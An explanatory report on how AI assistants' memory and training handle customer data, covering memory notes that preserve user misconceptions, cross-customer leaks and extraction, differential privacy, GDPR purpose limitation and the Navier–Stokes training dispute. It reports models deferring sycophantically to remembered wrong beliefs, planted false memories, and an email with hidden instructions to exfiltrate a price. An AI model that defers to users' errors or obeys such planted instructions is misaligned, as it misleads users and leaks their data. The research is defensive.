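Memory software usually saves short notes instead of whole conversations, and a note can preserve an error without its correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well* with simulated users who expressed a misconception to an assistant. The researchers then asked models related questions and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

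| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from one of three commercial memory systems | 2.6% to 3.7% | 18.1% to 41.2% |

The conversation itself did little damage, but the notes did more because they often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objection. In A's case, the store might record that the owner expects rates to fall, but not that the assistant had shown her figures suggesting otherwise. If the user openly admitted the mistake, the notes usually recorded that. For Mem0, the system with the highest rate on moral questions, the rate then fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

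Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tried recording both sides of the conversation. Including the assistant's replies in what Mem0 extracted cut its rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short summary of the whole exchange cut it to 12.8%. Both changes slightly improved the recall of ordinary facts. However, the first change often merged the misconception and its correction into one contradictory opinion and attributed it to the user, so a better system would have to record who said what.

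Storing facts in a personal adapter instead of notes could make a system even less truthful. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compares the two for 50 invented people. The adapters were 47 points better at matching a person's style, but 90 points worse at declining to answer when the history didn't contain the requested fact. Part of the 90-point gap may come from the explicit instruction to abstain that accompanied the retrieved text. Still, the result is one more reason to keep A's prices in notes and use an adapter, if at all, for the tone of its letters.

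Other people can also plant false memories deliberately, like the shipper whose email says that A's manager has already agreed to $1,900. If the software saves this as a plain fact, the model has no way of telling it from a genuine note a month later, and nobody at A would know to correct it. (The assistant might even treat such a note as permission to accept the price.)

One remedy is to save each memory with a level of confidence as well as the source, which Ding and colleagues' format already includes. The shipper's statement would be saved as "claimed by the shipper in an email, unconfirmed". The software would have to set these labels itself, because a dishonest email can include the word "confirmed". Repetition shouldn't raise the level of confidence. Three emails from one shipper are still one source, and the assistant gains no new evidence by repeating the claim in a letter and saving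 the letter.

The label should distinguish "the owner expects rates to fall" from "rates are falling", even when the source is trustworthy. A's owner is the best authority on what she expects, but her expectation is weak evidence about the market.

The experiments on recording both sides support keeping the source, but they didn't test a separate confidence level for each memory. Bensal and colleagues tested the nearest thing, a general warning that any memory might be an opinion or a misconception. It reduced Mem0's rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5% and lowered recall of ordinary facts by one percentage point. Individual labels might work better, because a warning about every memory doesn't indicate which ones are doubtful.

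### Withholding profiles from questions of fact

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that remembering a user's mistake can make a model's factual answers less accurate. It tested three models on neutral factual questions, with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. All three models were less accurate with the remark, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

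Such errors could spread to the people who rely on the answers. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students who asked larger models about facts the students didn't know. When the larger models had access to a personal history, the accuracy of the students' later answers dropped by an average of 10.5%. Real people might check a doubtful answer, so this experiment shows a possible harm but doesn't measure its size.

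Memories can also be correct. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, when simulated users held correct beliefs, the stored notes corrected 38% to 43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine. A provider that withheld every memory would lose this benefit, along with answers that depend on a customer's circumstances.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the question is a poor compromise. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only closely similar memories, the strictest setting reduced deference from 88% to 14% but raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Similarity is the wrong test here because the owner's opinion about Atlanta rates closely resembles a question about them. Having another language model choose the memories left deference almost unchanged.

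A better rule would depend on whether the correct answer varies by customer. If it is the same for every customer, as with the current price of diesel, the model should answer without using the customer's opinions, identity or claimed expertise. If the question is whether a quote includes A's usual surcharge, the model needs A's record of that surcharge, with its source. Many questions combine the two. For "Should we raise our Atlanta rates?", the assistant could first assess the market without A's profile and then apply A's costs.

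Software won't always sort questions correctly, so it could also produce one answer with the profile and one without, and look for differences in the facts. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting sycophancy. Answering twice would roughly double the computation, but the provider could reserve it for questions where an error would be serious. Sun and colleagues propose a check inside the model that needs less computation. It estimates whether personal information is distorting a factual answer, and reduces that information's influence only if it is. The check requires access to the model's internal activity, so a customer who rents a closed model couldn't add it.

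Instructions alone are less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write a prompt that told models never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. The prompt worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other three models tested still deferred to the memories at high rates. A provider would therefore have to test the instruction again whenever it changed the model behind A's assistant, even if A's notes stayed the same.

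## Whether one customer's information can be kept from another

Notes that mislead A's own staff harm only A and its shippers. If the same notes reached A's rival, broker B, A would lose its bargaining position. A's lowest price of $2,200 could reach B through the weights of a model that both firms use, a shared search index or memory store, a cache, or an agent that works for both firms.

### Text memorised in shared weights

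Training a model on a text makes the model more likely to produce that text. It can reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Recovering such a passage by prompting the model is called extraction. Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from a language model in 2021, and Nasr and colleagues did so with an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. Developers have since added safeguards against extraction.

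Those safeguards failed in tests that Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues ran in August and September 2025 and reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without any trick to get around their safeguards. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, averaged over particular models and methods.

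A famous novel appears in training data many times, whereas A's price may appear once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured the effect of repetition. The researchers added 800 secrets, all email addresses or phone numbers, to the training data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the words that had come before each secret. Gemma-2-2B revealed 46.9% of the secrets that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none at ten appearances but 61.7% at fifty. In a test that used the same 50 secrets at every level, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from zero at one appearance to 98% at fifty, so the choice of secrets doesn't explain the increase.

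*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports recovering 33.5% of phone numbers that appeared only once in fine-tuning data from Llama-3.2-1B, and 44.8% from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Noor and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found little extraction when data was repeated only a few times. Because these results differ so much, a provider can't promise customer A that some number of repetitions is safe.

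The experiment by Noor and colleagues favoured the attacker, who knew the words leading up to each secret. B wouldn't know how A's employee phrased her comment. Noor and colleagues had also trained the models to give such details as answers, whereas A's price appeared only in an input. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) warns that models can also memorise details that appear only in their inputs.

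The price may also appear in training data more often than A expects. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a price mentioned at the start of a 20-message exchange appears in 20 requests. A provider that trained on raw requests without removing duplicates would train on it 20 times. A's usual practices, such as its $150 charge for slow warehouses, would recur in thousands of quotes.

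### Limiting one customer's influence

The main protection for shared weights is differential privacy. It compares training with certain data to training without it, and requires that no result be much more likely in one case than in the other. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the training process, including its random steps. D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one unit of data, and the inequality must hold whichever of them includes that unit. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that answer "$2,200" when someone asks for A's lowest price. The number ε limits how much the extra data can multiply the probability of such a result, and δ allows a small further increase. If both are zero, the model learns nothing from the data.

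In the usual method, the training algorithm works out how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size, a step called clipping. It then sums the changes and adds random noise, which hides whether any one example was present.

What this protects depends on the unit of data. Most studies use a single text record. Suppose a provider trains with δ = 0 and ε = 0.01 per record. Adding or removing one record can then change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1.01. But A has 1,000 records in the data. Removing them one at a time takes 1,000 steps, and each can change the probability by that factor, so the limit for A as a whole is

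e^(1,000 × 0.01) = e^10 ≈ 22,000.

A is protected only at ε = 10, although the provider can truthfully advertise 0.01. At ε = 10, a result that had a one-in-a-million chance without A's data could have a chance of up to 2.2% with it.

This is a worst case, and researchers have found tighter limits for the usual training method. But the simple rule gives an even weaker guarantee when δ isn't zero, because for k records δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). In A's case that factor is about 2.2 million, so a δ of 0.00001 per record becomes about 22. Since no probability exceeds 1, the formula then guarantees nothing.

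Protecting each record separately gives the weakest protection to the customers who contribute the most records. In the emails from the energy company Enron that Chua and colleagues used, half the senders had no more than two training records, but one had 5,049. A provider can instead limit every customer to b records and divide the privacy budget by b, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes. With a limit of ten records and ε = 0.01 for each record, customer A would be covered at ε = 0.1, but 990 of its records would go unused.

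Chua and colleagues also test a method that treats each user as the unit. At each step, the algorithm picks a batch of users, averages the changes from each user's records, clips each user's average and adds noise. The guarantee then covers everything a user contributed. For business customers, the unit has to be the whole firm, since ten of A's employees might each mention the $2,200. If each employee were covered at ε = 1, the firm would again be covered only at ε = 10.

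The limit must also cover all releases combined. If a provider retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, and protects A at ε = 0.1 each time, simple addition gives a total of ε = 10 after 100 releases, or about three weeks.

### The cost in accuracy

In *DP-LAC*, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of protecting all of a customer's data. They divided training data among 1,000 simulated clients and trained TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights, to classify text.

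| Task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 92.3% | 86.4% | 78.1% | 67.7% | 50% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 83.2% | 67.9% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 76.6% | not reported | 46.3% | not reported | 33% |

The best protected score on film reviews, 86.4%, came with a weak guarantee, because e^8 is almost 3,000. Each figure is an average of only three runs. A provider with more customers should do better, because the noise is added to the sum of their contributions and matters less as that sum grows. A general assistant would therefore benefit more than one sold only to freight brokers.

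Protection by record also reduces a model's performance. Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5 per record and recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts, but the models became worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Repetitions at which at least half the secrets came out, without protection | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with differential privacy |
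|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | More than 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The formula does not explain the complete absence of leaks, because for a secret in 50 records it gives ε = 250, which is no protection at all. The absence of leaks is encouraging, but it applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. Clipping without noise preserved accuracy but did not reliably prevent leaks. At 50 repetitions, it raised Gemma-3-1B's leak rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

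Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a test of about a million samples, but the model answered 11.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for a similar model trained without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee (ε = 2) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to a person or firm, and it counts repeated sequences separately.

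Differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics. The source articles supported 37.7% of its claims when it was trained without differential privacy. The figure fell to 33.8% at ε = 16, a difference that may be due to chance, and to 31.6% at ε = 8. The model stated false things where it had failed to learn the facts, rather than just leaving them out. A provider that used this method to protect A's price could therefore make every customer's assistant less honest.

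All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and none of the studies measured the cost for a leading model.

### Shared indexes and memory stores

B could also receive A's price from a model that has never trained on it. Search indexes often find documents close in meaning to a request by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If A's and B's documents are in the same index, an innocent question from B about refrigerated loads to Atlanta could bring up A's note.

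*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes less obvious leaks. Someone with access to the embeddings can reconstruct text from them, and similarity scores can reveal that a document exists. Researchers have also made agents reveal other users' records stored in the agents' memory. The survey gives no leak rate that A could use to estimate its own risk. Such figures may be scarce because research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, as Ding and colleagues found in a survey of 435 works.

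Access control before retrieval protects A's notes. The software limits each search to the requesting customer's own entries before it looks for a match. It should identify the customer from the login, because anyone can type "I work for A" into a request. If the software instead searches everything and tells the model to withhold A's notes from other customers, A depends on the model's judgement. Lahjouji and Colaco report that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly.

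Adding noise to the similarity scores is a poor substitute for separating the notes. In *ScoreShield* (2026), Gemma 3 12B answered 55% of questions correctly with an ordinary index. With noise at ε = 1 it answered 39%, which was below its baseline of 46%. At ε = 100 its accuracy was again 55% in one configuration, but the formal guarantee was meaningless because e^100 has 44 digits. A and B don't need to search each other's notes, so separating them doesn't reduce accuracy for either firm.

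### Shared caches

A cache saves finished work so that the provider doesn't have to repeat it. One kind stores whole answers and returns them when someone asks a similar question. If the software doesn't check who is asking, B could receive an answer written for A, including the $2,200. Another kind stores the model's intermediate calculations for text that many requests share. B would never see that text, but an unusually quick response could show B that someone had recently sent the same words.

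Lahjouji and Colaco mention that data may need to be deleted from caches, but they don't include caches among the six kinds of data source whose leaks they review. Their survey therefore doesn't estimate how often caches leak.

A provider can prevent this kind of leak by giving each customer a separate cache. This loses some of the savings from caching, because the provider must process the same text once for each customer, but it can still share a cache for instructions it wrote itself. The separation has to cover everything that affects the answer. For example, if the software reuses a harmless-looking cached reply to "What is our minimum for Atlanta?" for a firm with a different minimum, it gives that firm another customer's figure.

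### An agent that serves both firms

Suppose brokers A and B use the same agent to book trucks, and both allow it to read their lowest prices. B asks for the average of brokers' lowest prices on the Chicago to Atlanta route. Only A and B work the route, and the agent answers $2,350. B knows that its own price is $2,500, so it can work out that A's is 2 × $2,350 − $2,500, or $2,200, even though the agent never stated A's price.

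Access control can't prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read the data. Information-flow control tracks the data after the agent has read it. The software labels A's price as belonging to A and B's as belonging to B, and anything calculated from both carries both labels. A fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model then blocks the average from going to B, because B may not receive information with A's label.

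The labels must also stay attached to the data in places that customers don't see. An agent could put A's price in a database query, in a message to another agent or in its own working notes. In one benchmark that Lahjouji and Colaco describe, total exposure was well above what the final answers alone revealed. A shipper's email could also contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the price elsewhere.

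It is simpler to run a separate agent for each firm, with its own memory and passwords. This keeps the firms' information from mixing inside an agent, but not in a database that more than one agent can write to.

### What each protection blocks

Federated learning keeps each customer's records on the customer's own computers, but it doesn't guarantee that the information in them stays there. The provider sends the shared model to each customer, whose computers train it on local records and return only the changes to its weights. Mehmood and colleagues note that these changes can reveal sensitive information. The provider then combines the changes into one model for everyone, so customer B could still receive something the model memorised from customer A. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add differential privacy to federated learning.

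| Protection | What it blocks | What it doesn't block | Maturity, according to Lahjouji and Colaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Collection of A's raw records by the provider | Leaks through the returned changes or the shared model | Not rated |
| Differential privacy for each customer | Most of A's influence on shared weights, if ε is small | Leaks from stored records, caches and agents | Emerging |
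| Access control before retrieval | Searches by B that would return A's entries | Leaks from shared weights, or from combining permitted data | Mature |
| Information-flow control | Movement of A's labelled data to B through an agent's work | Leaks from shared weights or wrongly labelled data | Emerging |
| Separate adapters | Entry of A's lessons into shared weights | Leaks from indexes and caches, or from loading the wrong adapter | Not rated |

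Lahjouji and Colaco use "mature" to mean well understood and ready to deploy. They recommend information-flow control to a builder who can add only one advanced mechanism, because it is the only one they compare that addresses inferences across a session as well as leaks that build up over several steps. Their ratings assume someone who is curious but follows the rules, so a determined attacker could defeat a protection they rate highly.

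Although the contamination test in *Separable Expert Architecture* didn't involve rivals, separate adapters still protect strongly against leaks through the weights, because a model can't memorise text it was never trained on. For brokers A and B, the best combination is separate adapters or notes, access control before every search, separate caches and separate agents. They need differential privacy only if they agree to pool some of their data.

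### What a contract can do

A contract can prevent leaks through shared weights if the provider promises never to train them on A's data and keeps that promise. If A agrees to pooled training, no clause can control what the weights retain, so A needs a technical limit. The contract should then specify ε and δ, the whole firm as the protected unit, and the number of releases the limit covers.

Contracts are less effective for indexes, caches and agents, because these must handle A's data to serve A. The provider can promise separation and still attach the wrong customer number to a request. A contract can require separate storage, prompt notice of a leak and compensation, but only working software can prevent the leak. The provider could also forbid B to look for A's data, but that wouldn't help if B received the $2,200 by accident.

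Even a model with a precise privacy guarantee needs testing. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that models trained with the same guarantee (the same ε and δ) could differ widely in how much they revealed when tested, depending on other training settings. Settings that made a model more useful often made it leak more.

### An audit of separation

An auditor can't test separation just by asking B's assistant for A's lowest price and checking whether it answers $2,200, because the assistant may guess correctly. If plausible prices run from $1,800 to $2,600 in steps of $50, there are only 17 possibilities. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also reproduce short text it has never seen. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for passages it had never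 seen as for passages from its training data.

They recommend comparing each suspected leak with similar text that the model can't have seen. An auditor could open two test accounts, one playing A and the other B, and invent a large number of prices for imaginary loads. A random selection would go into A's account, and the rest would serve as controls. After the provider's normal training, the auditor would measure how probable the model considers each price when B asks. For each planted price, the calculation is

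p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1).

With 999 controls and a 1% risk of a false alarm, a planted price counts as memorised only if it scores above the tenth-highest control. The risk applies to each price separately, so an auditor who tests 200 planted prices should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has leaked.

A system can pass the test and still have the price in its weights. Cooper and colleagues found book passages that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised but was so unlikely to produce that no realistic number of attempts would extract them. A's concern is whether B could obtain the price in practice. If a leak occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The auditor should also run the test on a copy of the system with a deliberate leak to check that the test can find one.

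Statistical signs of memorisation cannot replace these attempts. Noor and colleagues tried to predict which secrets their models would leak, using a method for detecting whether a text was in the training data. It ranked a leaked secret above an unleaked one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same planted prices can test the index, the caches and the agents, first separately and then together. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through all its data sources under one privacy policy. A system could therefore pass a test of each part and still leak when an agent copies a database entry into memory and later sends it to another agent. The auditor needs to see the searches, stored notes and messages between agents, as well as the answers. Every retrieval record should show which customer asked and which customer owned the result, so software can flag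 any mismatch.

The provider would have to repeat the audit after each significant change. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier, even if previous tests didn't reveal it. If the provider releases a new version every five hours, the tests must run automatically before each release, and the outside auditor checks that the tests still find the deliberate leak.

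## Whether learning can be held to agreed purposes and kept from harming the customer

A provider could pass every test for leaks between brokers A and B and still use A's lowest price for its own purposes. It could build that price into a freight-rate index, or use it to bargain against A on behalf of a shipper. Purpose limitation and duties of loyalty govern what the provider may do with what the system learned from A, whereas separation governs only which customers receive it.

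### What European law accepts as "improving the service"

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes, although the law makes allowances for research, statistics and public archives. If an organisation wants to use the data for something new, and has neither the person's consent nor a law that provides for the new use, Article 6(4) tells it to consider:

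- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

"Improving the service" may be too vague a purpose even before anyone considers this list. It could cover repairing a fault in A's assistant or training a model that A's rivals will use. In a 2013 opinion on an earlier law with the same rule, Europe's data protection authorities gave a similar phrase, "improving users' experience", as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague.

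In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a technical fault. The court accepted that testing and repair could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, because faults could harm the service customers had paid for. But Digi could not keep the copy longer than the testing and repair required.

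Applied to the comment in which A's employee revealed the $2,200, the test would probably come out like this:

| New use of the comment | Connection with the negotiation it was meant for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why the assistant mishandled A's quote | Close, and A benefits | Compatible, if the provider then deletes its copy |
| Training a model for all brokers | Weaker, and A's rivals also benefit | Doubtful, and dependent on notice and safeguards |
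| Selling a freight-rate index | Very weak | Probably incompatible |
| Bargaining against A | The opposite of what A wanted | Incompatible |

The GDPR protects people, however, and A is a company. The record that a particular employee made the comment is personal data, but the price alone generally isn't. A provider that removed everything identifying her could keep the $2,200 figure without breaking this rule, so A needs a contract that applies the same limits to its business information.

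A provider can also avoid the compatibility test by naming model training as a purpose when it collects the data. It then needs a legal basis for the training, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can sometimes justify training an AI model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Training on private instructions to an assistant is harder to justify, because the people who write them don't expect strangers to read them.

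The rules are stricter for a provider that handles personal data on A's behalf. Under Article 28, it may act only on A's instructions. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it takes on full legal responsibility for that use.

The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. A new article would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. Another change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. Providers must meet the existing rules unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

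The new article would make the legal basis for training more certain, but it would not by itself allow providers to train on every old conversation, because the law separately requires a compatible purpose. The narrower definition could matter more to customers, because a provider that removed the names from its chats and couldn't restore them might no longer have to apply purpose limitation to those chats.

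### Quiet changes to terms

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may violate this ban if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning wasn't a new rule, but the FTC had already brought cases on the same principle. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, because the company had rented out customers' information after promising not to and had applied a revised privacy policy to data it already held.

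If a provider announces in June that it will train on conversations from July onwards, A can leave or change what it types, but if the change is retroactive and also covers last year's conversations, A can do nothing about what it has already revealed. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it required users to respond and applied the change only to new or resumed chats, which avoids the worst of this problem. Atlassian and GitHub also announced their changes in advance.

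Lawsuits since then have shown that a change in a company's terms proves little about how it uses customers' data. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages for AI training and then revised its privacy policy to cover this up. He dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn produced evidence that it had not done so. Customers could not have settled the question by reading the new terms, because only LinkedIn had the necessary records.

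In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies whose call centres used Google's AI sued Google under California's wiretapping law. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use their calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. This early ruling was not a finding against Google, but if other courts follow it, a provider could reduce its legal risk by making the forbidden use impossible as well as promising to avoid it.

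### Labels that travel with the record

Software can enforce a purpose if each record has a label listing its permitted uses. Ding and colleagues' memory format already has a scope field that could hold this list. For A's price, the list might be "negotiate this load for A" and omit training, market research and sales. Before any program reads the record, the software compares the program's declared purpose with the label and refuses access if they don't match.

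The label must also follow the data into anything made from it. Engineers at Meta described such a system in *How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale* (2024). They label data with its restrictions, and when a program reads the data, the software checks each place the program tries to send it. The system can first record violations without blocking them, so engineers can fix legitimate programs before blocking begins.

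If a program combines several records, the result may be used only for purposes that all of them permit:

permitted uses of the result = uses permitted by record 1 ∩ uses permitted by record 2 ∩ …

If A's price may be used only in A's negotiations and B's only in B's, the two prices have no permitted use in common, so nobody may use their average. That is the right result for two rivals, but the same rule is unworkable for a model trained on everything. If one record in 10,000 may not be used for a certain purpose, a training set of a million records contains about 100 such records, and the restriction would apply to the whole model.

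The provider also cannot attach separate labels to parts of the trained model. Suppose that in one training step A's record would raise a weight by 0.003, B's would lower it by 0.001 and a third customer's would raise it by 0.004. The algorithm averages the three and raises the weight by 0.002. Many other combinations would have produced the same change. The next step starts from the new value, so A's record also affects how the model learns from later records. After millions of steps, nobody can point to the weights that hold A's price and forbid their use in a purchasing assistant.

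Labels on customer data stop working reliably once training begins. "May train a shared model" must therefore be a separate permission, and the software must reject every record that lacks it before training. The provider should also keep a list of the records used in each training run, so that it can tell a customer who asks whether its data was used. An adapter trained on only one customer's data is easier to control, because the whole adapter can carry that customer's label.

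Removing names can make this control harder. If a provider deletes the link between a conversation and its customer before storing the conversation for training, it may be unable to apply that customer's later instructions. It could avoid this by keeping the list of permitted uses when it removes the name, and recording a digital fingerprint of the text so that it can find the conversation again.

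Brown suggests looking beyond individual records to what he calls canonical documents, which set out a firm's approved methods, decision rules and accumulated lessons. A system learns how the firm works more directly from these documents than from any invoice. A could put a stricter label on its pricing manual than on its routine quotes, and its contract could specify what the provider's system may learn as well as who owns the files.

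### When the data changes owner

Labels and promises need to still apply after a sale. Character.AI, whose users hold long and often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

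That exception protects under-18s, who have the strongest claim to protection. But if Character.AI trained its models on their chats and sells those models with the platform, the buyer will still receive whatever the models learned from those chats. The buyer will also receive the conversations of adults who confided in the company's characters.

American bankruptcy law gives consumers some protection. A company whose privacy policy forbade it to transfer personal information generally can't break that policy by selling the information in bankruptcy unless a court approves the sale after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to examine it. This review isn't required if the policy already allows transfers to a buyer, as many do. The law also defines personal information as details that individuals gave to obtain something for personal, family or household use, which excludes a freight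 broker's prices.

Google's proposed purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data shows what falls outside that definition. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, and its archive includes messages that staff wrote to run an airline, a purpose unrelated to training AI. The archive may also contain the negotiating positions of suppliers who never dealt with Google.

The same could happen to A's shippers. If A went bankrupt, its assistant's memory store might be among its most valuable assets, and B might be the highest bidder. A shipper could ask A for a contract clause that forbids any transfer of its records to another broker. A needs a similar clause with its AI provider, under which permission to learn ends when the provider changes owner unless A renews it. Cursor's customers would have had more control over SpaceX's use of their data if their terms had included such a clause.

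### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge learned that OpenAI had solved the problem they were working towards. They had been putting unpublished drafts into one of OpenAI's products. Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes their work as a personal project.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow blowup, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly.

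Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces both efforts to published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid. The prize problem requires that force to be smooth, but in the combined solution it no longer was. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have found a way to keep it smooth.

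Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for almost a year, with heavy use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. For OpenAI's side, the main source is the company's own account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Together the sources give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
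| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| August 22 | They have a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | The agents prove blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations |
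| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and contacts the pair |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the pair's results and describes his dealings with OpenAI |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had first proved blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force, in about 50 hours. The company then gave that result to other agents and moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. These agents could read a stored copy of the internet. During the work, OpenAI replaced the model with a version with more training.

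Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when he asked again about training. He said he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

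OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. According to TNW, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data for this purpose. But OpenAI concedes in its published account that it "cannot rule out" the possibility, which it considers unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

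These statements are consistent because an agent that never opens the pair's drafts could still run on a model trained on them. Buckmaster had asked about both lookup and training, but OpenAI's first reply covered only lookup.

The day after publishing its proof, OpenAI went further and told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period began in early July, so the statement covers the breakthrough of August 15. It doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or cover the earlier part of the project, which had lasted almost a year and whose drafts could already have shown which approach the pair had chosen. If OpenAI is confident because no user data entered the model's training after a certain date, it could publish that date.

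Whether the pair's data was eligible for training depends on their accounts. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products. Switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't change Codex's separate control for training on a user's full coding environment. According to Live Science, it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement.

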